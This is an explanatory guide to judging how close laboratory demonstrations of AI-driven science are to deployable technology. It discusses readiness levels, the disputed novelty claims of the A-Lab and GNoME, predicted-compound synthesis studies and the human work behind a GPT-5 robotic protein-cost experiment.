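# How to judge whether a laboratory demonstration points to deployable technology and near-term capability

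## What a laboratory demonstration is, and what lies between it and deployment

A laboratory demonstration is a result that developers obtain under conditions they chose and prepared, and report to show that something can be done. A deployable technology is a system that people other than its developers can run for its purpose, at a known cost and failure rate. Announcements about AI-run experiments, new processors and skilled robots mostly describe laboratory demonstrations, but readers mostly want to know about deployable technology. The distance between the two varies widely, but it can be estimated.

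Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one spent a month using an AI system and a robotic laboratory to find a new chemical reaction, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Almost none of the first 384 experiments worked, because two ingredients were incompatible. Chemists found the fault, and later rounds succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and then 6 of 7.

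One reader will conclude from this that machines now discover chemistry. Another will notice who found the fault and conclude that the machine is a fast pair of hands. A research director at a drug company may wonder whether to order such a laboratory, and an investor may wonder in which year every drug company will have one. They all have the same numbers in front of them, but they are thinking of different claims:

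1. The effect exists: the reaction happens and gives the intended product.
2. The system produces the effect reliably.
3. Other people can build or buy the system and afford to run it.
4. The system will be in use by a given date.

### What each claim needs

One success is enough to show that an effect exists, provided that somebody has checked it with proper controls and independent measurement. The amount of automation does not affect whether the check is sound. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, the Chinese science reporter 张 (2026) describes a separate Google project in which AI agents design molecules and test them on a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to have found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. Without that control, the system would have logged a false discovery. Heavy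 human help does not weaken a claim that an effect exists, so if the Molecule.one reaction works in a flask, it does not matter who spotted the bad ingredient.

Reliability needs a denominator, meaning the full number of attempts from which the developers drew the reported successes. The final protocol worked in six of seven trials, or 86%, but that is very few trials. Pooling all three rounds, and assuming that only one of the first 384 experiments worked, gives 44 out of 487, or 9%, but this mixes the final protocol with experiments meant to find it. Neither figure is the reliability of the system. If the claim is that the system can take a new problem and return a working reaction, the denominator is the number of problems, which was one. The system solved that problem with at least one intervention, which is any human act during a run that the system needed in order to continue or succeed.

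Accurate reports of the same demonstration can also give different success rates, depending on which step they count. AutoLabs, a program from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot called Big Kahuna. R&D World reports that AutoLabs reached 100% success at loading instructions onto the hardware for four of five test experiments and had occasional trouble with the fifth. The robot fully executed two of the five.

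Repeating a run in the developers' own laboratory, however often, shows little about whether anyone else could do it, because the developers contribute labour that isn't counted in the cost and knowledge that isn't in the documentation. According to PNNL (2026), setting up an experiment on an autonomous robot can take weeks of discussion between a scientist and an engineer, and the laboratory built AutoLabs to shorten that work. But R&D World notes that the evaluation covered one laboratory and one instrument, so the time saved elsewhere is unknown. The evidence to look for is an outside group that installed the system from its documentation, together with the purchase price, the running costs and the hours of skilled labour per experiment. For a physical product such as a chip, manufacturing readiness also matters, meaning whether a factory can make it in quantity.

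When a technology comes into use depends mostly on facts outside the laboratory, such as budgets, regulation and the quality of the existing method. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory, meaning automated equipment whose software uses each result to choose the next experiment. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanomaterials brighter. The search was fast, but the article adds that industrial use of the materials needs further development and testing.

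Each of the four claims can hold before the previous one is fully established. Imperfect systems often go into use when their failures have minor consequences. The headline of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, fairly describes equipment that is both unreliable and in use. A reader who expects no adoption until reliability is nearly perfect will predict adoption too late.

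### The readiness scale, level by level

Engineers use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to describe how far a technology has progressed from a first result to a working product. NASA introduced the scale, which runs from level 1 (basic principles observed) to level 9 (a system proven in operation). *Technology Readiness Levels*, an explanation from the US government's audit office, GAO, calls TRLs the most common measure for communicating how ready a technology is to be included in a product, and places laboratory demonstrations at around level 4.

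The table shows an imagined product at each level of the scale. The product is a reaction-finding laboratory that a drug company could buy, similar in purpose to the Google and Molecule.one system. The middle column condenses NASA's usual wording for levels 1 to 4 and the National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* for levels 5 to 9.

| Level | Stage reached | The reaction-finding laboratory |
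|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Chemists see that measured yields can guide the choice of the next conditions |
| 2 | Concept for an application | A team writes down a design for a machine that receives a wanted reaction and returns a protocol |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Software proposes conditions, a chemist tries them by hand, and they beat random choices |
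| 4 | Components validated in the laboratory | Planner, robot and analyser complete the loop on the developers' bench |
| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | The loop works with ordinary stockroom chemicals and with problems that outsiders set |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | A complete machine runs for weeks in a mock-up of a customer's laboratory |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | A customer's chemists run the machine on their own projects |
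| 8 | Final system qualified by test | The version for sale meets its specification under expected conditions |
| 9 | Final system proven in use | Customers depend on the machine for routine work |

A relevant environment is a test setting that reproduces the important conditions of use, and an operational environment is the actual setting of use. In *RAIL*, a proposal for grading AI projects automatically from written descriptions, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) assign levels 1 to 4 of the scale to the laboratory, 5 and 6 to relevant or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 to operation. They prefer the test setting to reported performance as the main criterion because a written description usually shows where a test took place, the criterion works in most fields, and the setting is related to how much risk remains before a result becomes a dependable product.

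At level 4 the parts work together, but the developers control nearly everything else. They choose the problem, fill the bottles and know which warnings they can ignore. On the published account, the Google and Molecule.one project belongs at about this level. Chemists adjusted the plan for the 384 experiments before the robots ran it, and chemists diagnosed the failure afterwards. The project tackled a real problem, with a new reaction and real chemicals, but the scale measures the maturity of the system, not the value of what it found. According to 张, Google itself describes its liquid-handling system as a research prototype and not a mature product, with researchers still reviewing sequences, checking plans and supervising the robot.

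Level 5 changes the surroundings in which the parts are tested. The National Academies ask for "reasonably realistic supporting elements" and a simulated environment. For the reaction-finding laboratory, that could mean bottles that have stood open, an analyser that other groups also use, and target reactions from chemists who have no stake in the outcome. At this level the developers learn which of their own habits the system depended on. Some preparation can be done in software. VERID, the framework in Google's liquid-handling project, keeps an updated digital copy of the workbench, including the arm's position, the volume in each well and the stock of pipette tips. Before it sends a command, it checks for collisions, attempts to draw up liquid that is not there, and mismatched containers. Such checks help with faults that someone thought to list, but in the Molecule.one project neither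 the people nor the AI system foresaw that two ingredients would be incompatible.

Level 6 requires a representative prototype, which the National Academies call a major step up from the loosely joined parts of level 5. In the running example, the developers would have one complete machine, run at full workload for a few weeks by an operator who learned the job from the manual. They could still repair it but would have to record every repair as an intervention. The setting is still an imitation of a customer's laboratory, so the developers still decide which features are important enough to imitate.

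At level 7 they lose that choice. This is another major step up under the TRL criteria, and the official example is a prototype in a testbed aircraft. For the reaction-finding laboratory, the equivalent is a customer's site, where chemists bring the reactions they need, including some the machine is badly suited to. Deliveries arrive late, two projects need the robot on the same day, and the engineer who understands the software is in another city. A prototype may work in these conditions and still be slower or more expensive than a chemist with a good technician. That comparison is not required by the TRL criteria but belongs in a field trial, which tests the technology with ordinary users, tasks and conditions, preferably against a comparison group.

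Laboratory tests are harder to classify for scientific equipment than for an aircraft part, because the equipment may be meant for use in a laboratory. A press release can truthfully say that a laboratory robot was tested in "real laboratory conditions" even if the test was only at level 4. The National Academies' examples for levels 5 and 6 include high-fidelity laboratory tests, so the word "laboratory" doesn't show which level a test reached. It is more useful to ask whose laboratory it was, who chose the problems and who was standing by.

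Levels 8 and 9 concern the final product. According to the National Academies, true system development almost always ends at level 8, but the last bug-fixing ends only at level 9. A fully qualified system therefore still has faults that appear only in use.

### Two versions of the scale for AI

NASA's scale suits a device with one fixed job, which many AI systems don't have. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore added a second dimension, in work that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published. Their paper, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), plots readiness against generality, the breadth of what a technology can do. Each technology has a readiness level for each layer of generality. The charts showed narrow technologies at high readiness levels and more general capabilities at much lower ones.

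The placement of the general systems dates from January 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, so nobody should quote it as the current state of AI. The method is less dated, and it can be applied to three descriptions of the reaction-finding laboratory: it finds conditions for one type of carbon–carbon bond, it finds conditions for any reaction a medicinal chemist requests, or it does laboratory research. Success at the narrow task might justify level 4 for the first description while the last remains at level 2. The level would also depend on the description for AutoDNA, an AI-run laboratory in Shanghai, because its demonstrations covered only nucleic acids and no cells or animals, as Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*.

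Vasquez and colleagues turn the idea into a rule by grading a project at the breadth its developers claim. If the claim is broad but the evidence is narrow, the project gets the level that the evidence supports for the broad claim, which is usually lower than the level for a narrower claim. If the developers restrict their claim, the grader assesses only the restricted claim. The rule protects against disbelief as much as hype. A machine that does one reaction dependably at ten companies is at level 9 for that reaction, even if a general robot chemist does not exist.

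In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues changed the scale in another way. Their levels run from 0 to 9, and a project must pass a review to leave each one. At Level 2, proof of principle, the team tests a method in simulated environments or on substitute data that closely match real conditions. It then decides whether to build a prototype, continue the research, or do some of both. They call a return to research a switchback, and regard it as common rather than a sign of mismanagement. Something similar happened in the Molecule.one project when the first round failed and the chemists went back from running experiments to the more basic question of which ingredients can share a container.

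At Level 4, a team demonstrates the technology in a real scenario, which tends to expose how noisy real data differ from clean research data. Lavin and colleagues observe that organisations often pause projects after the Level 4 review to wait for a better time. At Level 5, other people in the organisation must be able to run the technology without relying on its developer. Many teams mistakenly skip this stage, and managers struggle to find resources for it, a problem sometimes called the valley of death. Technology deployed at Level 9 still needs continuous monitoring, because a machine-learning system's input data can change after launch and its performance can decline without anyone noticing.

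The two scales number their stages differently. Vasquez and colleagues match Lavin's Level 2 to ordinary TRL 3, and Lavin's Level 4 to TRL 5. An announcement of a "level 4" system is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers say which scale they are using.

### What a level leaves out

A readiness level does not indicate when a technology will be deployed, how likely it is to reach the next level, or what it will cost. The levels are in order, but the steps between them are not equal in length, and estimating how long projects spend between levels requires separate evidence. It is therefore a mistake to infer from level 4 alone that a technology is ten years away, or from level 7 alone that it is nearly here. An operational prototype, for example, can cost far more than any buyer will pay.

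A single number also gives little information about a system's parts. Lavin and colleagues set the level of a system at that of its lowest part, which at least prevents a mature robot arm from raising the rating of a system with an untested planner. Suppose one reaction-finding laboratory has a robot at level 9, an analyser at level 8 and planning software at level 4, while another has all three at level 4. Both systems are at level 4, but the first needs work on one piece of software and the second needs work on nearly everything. Averaging the levels would not help, because the numbers only rank the stages. It is better to ask for the level of each part.

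An AI system can also be technically mature without being fit for use. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies by Browne and others in which commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, scored as low as level 1 on a scale that also took account of governance, data and the readiness of the people involved. Expert panels assign the levels by judgement, not always consistently, and a developer grading its own system has an obvious incentive to rate it highly.

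So the scale is a good way of describing where a system has worked, and the forecast has to come from elsewhere. The checks below go in order, because a failure at an early one can make the later ones pointless:

1. Check that the result is real and new.
2. Count the human help, including every intervention.
3. Measure reliability over the full denominator.
4. Examine the hardware: what it costs, what it needs around it, and whether anyone can manufacture it.
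5. Look for field trials.
6. Find a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate, and its base rate: the share of those cases that reached the outcome in question, or the time they took.
7. Write the forecast. Adjust the starting estimate by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and fix the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the forecast came true.

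## Checking that the reported result is real and new

Before asking how far a result is from use, a reader needs to know whether it happened and whether anyone had done it before. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. What did the developers measure?
2. What else could produce the same measurement?
3. What did they count as a success?
4. New compared with what?
5. Were the test cases in the training data?
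6. Who has repeated the result?

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a good example because outside chemists asked most of these questions in public and the developers later changed their figures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) announced the lab's first big run. According to Chemistry World (2024), the original claim was that the lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a 71% success rate. In 2026 the developers published a corrected figure of 36 out of 57, and they no longer claim that the compounds were new to science.

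### How the A-Lab makes and identifies a compound

The loop starts with a predicted compound. The Materials Project, a public database, holds calculated energies for known and hypothetical crystals. Chemists can use these energies to work out whether a hypothetical crystal would be stable or would lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. The stable compounds form a boundary called the convex hull, and a compound's height above the hull, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, indicates how unstable it should be. The A-Lab's developers picked targets on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

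Software then proposes up to five recipes for each target. One model, trained on published syntheses, finds the known materials most similar to the target and selects the same starting powders, and another predicts a furnace temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and load it into an X-ray diffractometer. A neural network identifies the compounds in the sample from the X-ray pattern, and a fitting program estimates the amount of each. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the laboratory counts the target as made. Otherwise, a planning algorithm uses the reactions observed so far to choose different powders or temperatures. The laboratory tried 353 recipes, about six per target, and 30% of them produced their targets.

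### What the developers measured, and what else fits it

The direct measurement was a diffraction pattern, a graph of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms in the crystal, and their heights depend on how many electrons are at each atomic position. Identifying a compound from the graph takes a further step called Rietveld refinement, in which software simulates the pattern of a proposed structure or mixture and adjusts the proposal until the simulated pattern resembles the measured one.

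A close match to the measured diffraction pattern shows only that the proposed structure is possible, because different structures can give the same pattern. According to *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026), the standard numerical measure of fit can make a match look better or worse than it is, so expert crystallographers look at the plotted pattern before they accept a refinement.

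Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, looked for other explanations of the A-Lab's patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They found that the most common alternative was a disordered version of the predicted compound. A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atomic sites. In an ordered compound each element has its own sites, while in a disordered one two elements share a set of sites at random. The calculations behind the databases cannot put half an atom of one element and half of another on the same site, so the databases list only ordered structures. Some of the compounds they list as hypothetical are therefore ordered versions of disordered substances that chemists have known for decades.

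To show that the ordered version of a compound is real, researchers have to detect the order. Order can add peaks to the X-ray diffraction pattern or change the heights of existing ones, but X-rays scatter from electrons, so elements with nearly the same number of electrons, such as tin (50) and antimony (51), look nearly the same. One A-Lab target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, has tin and antimony in separate places, and its simulated pattern is almost identical to that of a known compound in which they are mixed. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's data with the known compound and a little tin oxide.

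For another target, Mg₃NiO₄, the data were good enough to tell whether the magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered. The two elements have very different numbers of electrons, so an ordered crystal would show extra peaks, including one at around 21 degrees. The measured pattern didn't have them. The atomic spacing was about a quarter of the way from that of pure magnesium oxide to that of pure nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. The ingredients had combined in the intended proportions, but the product belonged to a well-studied family of mixed oxides.

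The data count against the prediction for Mg₃NiO₄ but cannot settle the matter for the tin compound. Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound in the tin case because nobody should infer a new substance from data that an old one explains equally well. That rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on the claim of a new substance, but it doesn't show that the ordered compound was absent. Leeman and colleagues also say repeatedly that a different recipe might still produce the predicted crystals.

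They examined 36 samples that the developers had classed as full successes, two of them after manual work, and found at least one of four faults in 35:

| Fault | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Fit too poor to support any identification | 18 |
| Fit made with a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
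| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Seven partial successes brought the total to 43 claimed compounds, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that none was new. Their case is stronger for some compounds than for others. They had to reconstruct the data from published graphs and do not call their fits definitive. The only sample without a listed fault, CaFe₂P₂O₉, is one of 18 phosphates whose patterns they matched to known materials only in a preliminary way.

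### What counted as success, and new compared with what

A target compound counted as made when it exceeded 50% of the sample. That threshold is reasonable for stopping a search algorithm, since a recipe that gives 55% is worth improving, but it is low for announcing a substance. Leeman and colleagues call it anomalous in solid-state chemistry, where the discoverer of a compound normally makes a nearly pure sample, partly to measure which elements it contains. The same measurement on a mixture gives only the average composition of everything in it.

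The developers also counted disordered versions of a target as successes. They justify this in the corrected text, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, by saying that the databases cannot represent disorder. That is fair for testing whether database entries lead chemists to powders they can make. But a success under this rule is not a discovery if the disordered version was already known.

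To choose new targets, the developers took entries that the Materials Project labels "theoretical", meaning that they are missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known inorganic crystals. They also removed compositions found in a handbook and in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. These checks could still miss known compounds, because many are absent from the ICSD, especially disordered ones, and the Materials Project has no disordered compounds at all. Szymanski and colleagues now acknowledge that earlier experimenters had reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

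The *Author Correction* explains that "new" was intended to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and that the original wording could be misread. Such a misreading was understandable, because the original title included the phrase "novel materials". The copy of the corrected article on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, still has a summary line that refers to 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

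### Whether the test cases were in the training data

A target is new to the platform if its recipe was not in the models' training data. Checking this is useful even when the compound is already known, because a model trained on the recipe may only be reproducing it. The developers found that one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, had been in the training data by mistake, and they removed it from the count. Leeman and colleagues had already traced that composition to a 1970 report.

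Removing one leaked target hardly changes the success rate, which falls from 41 out of 58 (71%) to 40 out of 57 (70%). It is harder to correct for materials in the training data that closely resemble the targets. Models trained on the literature supplied the recipes for 30 of the 36 successes that remain in the corrected paper, and those recipes worked more often when the training data included a very similar material. This isn't cheating, since human chemists also reason from similar materials, but the success rate applies to targets that resemble well-documented materials and is a poor guide to unfamiliar chemistry.

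A more serious leak affected MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for proposing new materials. Its developers presented a tantalum–chromium oxide as proof that the model could predict a novel compound, but Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reports that the compound came from the training dataset. He also warns that such tools often misclassify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. A search for leaked test cases therefore has to include disordered versions, because searching only for the exact ordered structure can miss them.

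### Who has repeated it

In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, gave the developers' first answer to their critics by posting additional data on LinkedIn. According to Chemistry World, he maintained that the laboratory had made the reported compounds. He conceded that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about the quality of the fits, but it doesn't address whether the compounds were new.

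The developers later refitted the patterns by hand and compared each target with known compounds that might explain the same peaks. They confirmed 36 successes and found four cases inconclusive. The journal had reviewers assess the new analysis. The corrected count follows from the original 41 by removing the leaked target and the four inconclusive ones, and the number of targets drops from 58 to 57. (The 36 samples in the critique are a different set, and the matching number is a coincidence.)

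All of this was re-analysis of the same X-ray data. A stronger check is for another laboratory to make the compound again, as physicists did with LK-99, the supposed room-temperature superconductor of 2023. Leeman and colleagues cite one such attempt for an A-Lab target, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇. Earlier chemists had mentioned this compound without solving its structure. Yamamoto and others studied it and found a different structure from the predicted one.

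Repeated runs of software are much weaker evidence, even when they agree. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that searched a shared materials database and settled on a top candidate that was physically impossible because its database entry was faulty. At least ten agents recorded warning signs, such as bare copper atoms and very low density, but treated them as reasons for the material's exceptional performance. One agent correctly calculated that the copper carried an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with chemical groups that were not in the file. Further runs could not have corrected the entry.

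Laboratories have since had people check more of the measurements. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,035 samples from the A-Lab, experts reviewed the automated refinements, redid those that were wrong and scored the reliability of each. They still could not reliably identify a small fraction of the candidate compounds. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), which covers 240 syntheses, a diffraction specialist tested the results against alternative explanations, but outsiders cannot see most of the fits because the target materials are secret.

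A substantial part of the A-Lab's claim still holds. Robots carried out hundreds of powder syntheses, and models trained on old papers found workable recipes for most of the targets. Some failures exposed mistakes in the database. The target YbMoO₄, for example, had looked stable because of a poor setting in the calculation. But the claim that the lab discovered 41 materials did not hold up, and neither did the idea that automated refinement could establish a new structure without expert review. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a system can raise its throughput without improving the evidence for its scientific claims.

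Leeman and colleagues observe that the original claim, if true, could have meant hundreds of new compounds a year. Given these findings, the 2023 run provides almost no support for a forecast of that kind, but it still provides most of the support it once did for a forecast that robots will take over routine powder synthesis.

### Thirty-four predictions in an arc furnace

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida have since tested database predictions under a stricter rule. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), they chose 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria. They made the samples by arc melting, fusing pieces of the elements with an electric arc under argon. They turned each sample over and remelted it several times, then held some at 1,000 °C for a week. Finally,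 they measured the diffraction patterns and compared ordered and disordered explanations for every sample.

| Outcome | Targets | What formed |
|---|---|---|
| Structure on the hull | 6 | The most stable structure according to at least one database |
| Another structure of the same compound | 2 | An ordered crystal slightly above the hull |
| Disordered parent | 10 | The same basic framework, with elements mixed on a site or with order that the data could not confirm |
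| Other solid solution | 1 | Mixed elements in an unrelated structure |
| Several compounds | 11 | Other compounds, mostly known ones where the team could identify them |
| Unresolved | 4 | A product that the team could not identify, and no sign of the predicted structure |

Under the Florida rule, a prediction succeeds only if the predicted ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. Three of 34 compounds (9%) passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after a week of heating.

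Even this count took some judgement. The group had selected GdPt₂Ge from OQMD, but the crystal that formed has the structure that Alexandria predicts. For three of the ten disordered parents, the data fit an ordered structure as well as a disordered one. In two of these, the ordering in doubt is between iron and cobalt, and the peaks that would reveal it are at most 0.04% as strong as the strongest peak. If all three were ordered and new, the total would be six.

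The other five targets that formed ordered crystals show how hard it is to establish novelty. A 1974 paper reported YCoSi₃ without a structure, so the group could supply the first one. YAl₃Cu₂ was a new composition, but its structure type was already known for the same three elements in other proportions. Earlier chemists had reported the remaining three, and the Florida group found those reports only in a later, more thorough literature search. One of the three, YSnCu, is in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labels it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab's developers had used to select their targets.

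### Why the success rates differ so much

The A-Lab's corrected success rate is 63% and Florida's is 9%. Much of the gap comes from how each group defined success. If the Florida group had accepted disordered versions and already known compounds, as the A-Lab's developers did, about 16 of its 34 targets (47%) would have passed. If Leeman and colleagues are right, the A-Lab's rate under Florida's definition is zero. The materials and methods also differed. The A-Lab made mostly oxides and phosphates and could try several recipes for each, while Florida made metallic compounds by a single method. Rapid cooling from the melt can lock in disorder, although two samples still lacked the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C.

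An earlier study by Gautier and others, which Di Gianluca and colleagues discuss at length, is harder to explain away. Gautier's group tried to make 16 predicted compounds, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure at compositions that nobody had reported. Gautier's group and the Florida group both used arc melting and judged success by nearly the same standard, so the gap between their success rates, 94% and 9%, most likely comes from their choice of targets.

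Gautier's group searched a single chemical family, with three elements in equal proportions and 18 outer electrons per formula unit, where chemists already had good intuitions about stability. The group calculated its own hulls instead of relying on public databases, and chose compounds with a large margin of stability. The six that formed as a single compound lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, about five times the median margin of the eight Florida targets that formed. Most of the group's products also combined elements that are unlikely to share a site.

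Florida's targets were a more mixed group. Of the 31 listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. A separate model estimated the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone. It put that chance above 50% for 14 targets, and none of those formed as predicted.

When Di Gianluca and colleagues looked back at their results, they found that the successful targets shared three properties: a predicted chance of disorder below 20%, a position below the OQMD hull, and no sign in a simulation that vibrations would make the structure unstable. Eleven targets had all three properties, and eight of these formed an ordered crystal, though not always the most stable one predicted. None of the other 23 targets formed one. This filter is useful, but the result probably overstates how well it works, because the group tested it on the same data they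 used to find it. Three of the eight successes were also previously known compounds, of the kind used to train such models. Excluding those three, five of the remaining eight targets formed an ordered crystal.

Di Gianluca and colleagues report that the few other tests of this kind mostly had poor results. Narayan and others attempted 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed. Prein and others made 7 of 16 database targets, but 6 of those 7 were already known. Before applying a success rate from any of these studies to a new list of predictions, readers should therefore check how the list's authors chose the targets.

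### GNoME and its 380,000 candidates

In the same month as the A-Lab paper, Google DeepMind announced the results of GNoME, an AI system that predicts stable crystals. Merchant and others reported 2.2 million structures below the previous convex hull, judged about 380,000 of them stable, and called this an order-of-magnitude expansion of the stable materials known to humanity. The structures came from calculations, and almost none had been measured.

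In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked whether the compounds on the list were credible, novel and useful. A credible compound is one that someone could make, and a novel one is more than a trivial extension of known compounds. They included usefulness because chemists usually call a compound a material only if it has a function. The pair read the first 250 entries in a public selection of about 2,000, then drew ten at random from the full list.

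They found that the entries varied in credibility. Many of the overall compositions were plausible, which gave them confidence in the underlying approach. But the list was full of entries that put elements in separate places in the crystal when those elements, such as neighbouring rare earths, would almost certainly mix in reality. This artificial order lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the effect is visible across the whole database. The four most common symmetry types on the list, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

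They traced all ten random entries to known structures. Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, for instance, becomes a known zirconium–iridium nitride if hafnium, niobium and zirconium are allowed to mix. They also found no demonstrated function for any of the compounds. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium.

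404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI* reported that none of the sampled structures passed the three-part test, but the sample was small for judging 380,000 compounds. If a quarter of the list were novel, a random sample of ten would still contain no novel compounds about 6% of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to include some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not found any.

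A Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stands by "all claims" in the paper, Silicon Republic reports. The company can defend the claim about the hull, because it concerns calculated energies and Cheetham and Seshadri did not show that the arithmetic was wrong. The claim about materials known to humanity is much harder to defend, because researchers had made or tested almost none of the listed materials. The list is still worth taking seriously. If only 1% of its entries were new compounds that chemists could make, there would be about 3,800 of them, but finding them would take better filters and a great deal of laboratory work.

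## Counting the human work in an autonomous experiment

A result can be real and new even if people did most of the work. But to judge how the system would do on the next problem, or what it would cost to run, a buyer needs to know which parts of the work the machine did. Announcements tend to cover this only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes AI models that design experiments, have robots carry them out and use the results to choose the next round. That is accurate for this project, but dozens of people also worked on it.

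The way to find out what they did is to list every decision and physical act in the experiment and write down who was responsible. Most experiments need eight entries:

1. Goal: who chose the problem and the measure of success?
2. Search space: who fixed the options that the system could choose from?
3. Protocol: who wrote the instructions for the instruments?
4. Reagents: who made, bought or adjusted the ingredients?
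5. Loading: who put supplies into the machines and took them out?
6. Repair: who found and fixed the faults?
7. Interpretation: who worked out what the data meant?
8. Confirmation: who repeated the result, and by what method?

How often each job comes up also matters. A technician loads supplies for every batch, but an engineer may write the instrument instructions only once for each type of experiment. Much of the human work happens before the run starts, so a count of interventions won't include it.

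### What people did in the GPT-5 laboratory

OpenAI's partner was Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the project cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without living cells. Technicians grow bacteria, break them open and keep the fluid, or lysate, which contains the cells' machinery for building proteins. They add DNA that encodes the desired protein, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield by its brightness. The $698 benchmark came from Michael Jewett's group at Stanford University, in a paper by Olsen and others.

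GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate holding 78 mixtures in four copies plus controls. A program checked the designs, robots mixed and incubated the ingredients, and software returned the yields to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds and six months, the robots ran 480 of these plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Jewett's group had tested 1,231, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Smith and colleagues give larger totals for the whole project, 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the 36,000 were tested in two months, but that was the time for the last three rounds only.

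People made substantial changes during the experiment. In the first round, GPT-5 noted in its notebook entries that yields varied by more than 40% between supposedly identical wells. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and changed others to stop ingredients from settling out. The typical variation then fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested so many extra reagents that the staff asked it to rank them, and then bought the ones on sale.

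After the third round, the staff switched to a different plasmid (the ring of DNA that encodes the protein) and improved how they made the lysate. For the fourth, they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, more detailed measurements and Olsen's paper, which contained the benchmark recipe. Performance then jumped, but because so many things had changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

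| Work | GPT-5 and the robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | Chose the problem and cost per gram as the target |
| Search space | Proposed more than 20 extra reagents | Set the plate layout, controls and allowed volumes, and supplied the reagents |
| Protocol | Chose the reagents and amounts for each mixture | Wrote all the instrument instructions |
| Reagents | | Made the lysate and stock solutions, and ordered the DNA in bulk |
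| Loading | Moved plates between instruments | Loaded and unloaded supplies |
| Repair | Flagged the inconsistent yields | Corrected the stocks, improved the plasmid and lysate, fixed the design checker |
| Interpretation | Analysed each round and wrote notebook entries | Guided the final summary and checked its yield figures |
| Confirmation | Retested promising mixtures in 96-well plates | Retested them by hand in 2-millilitre tubes |

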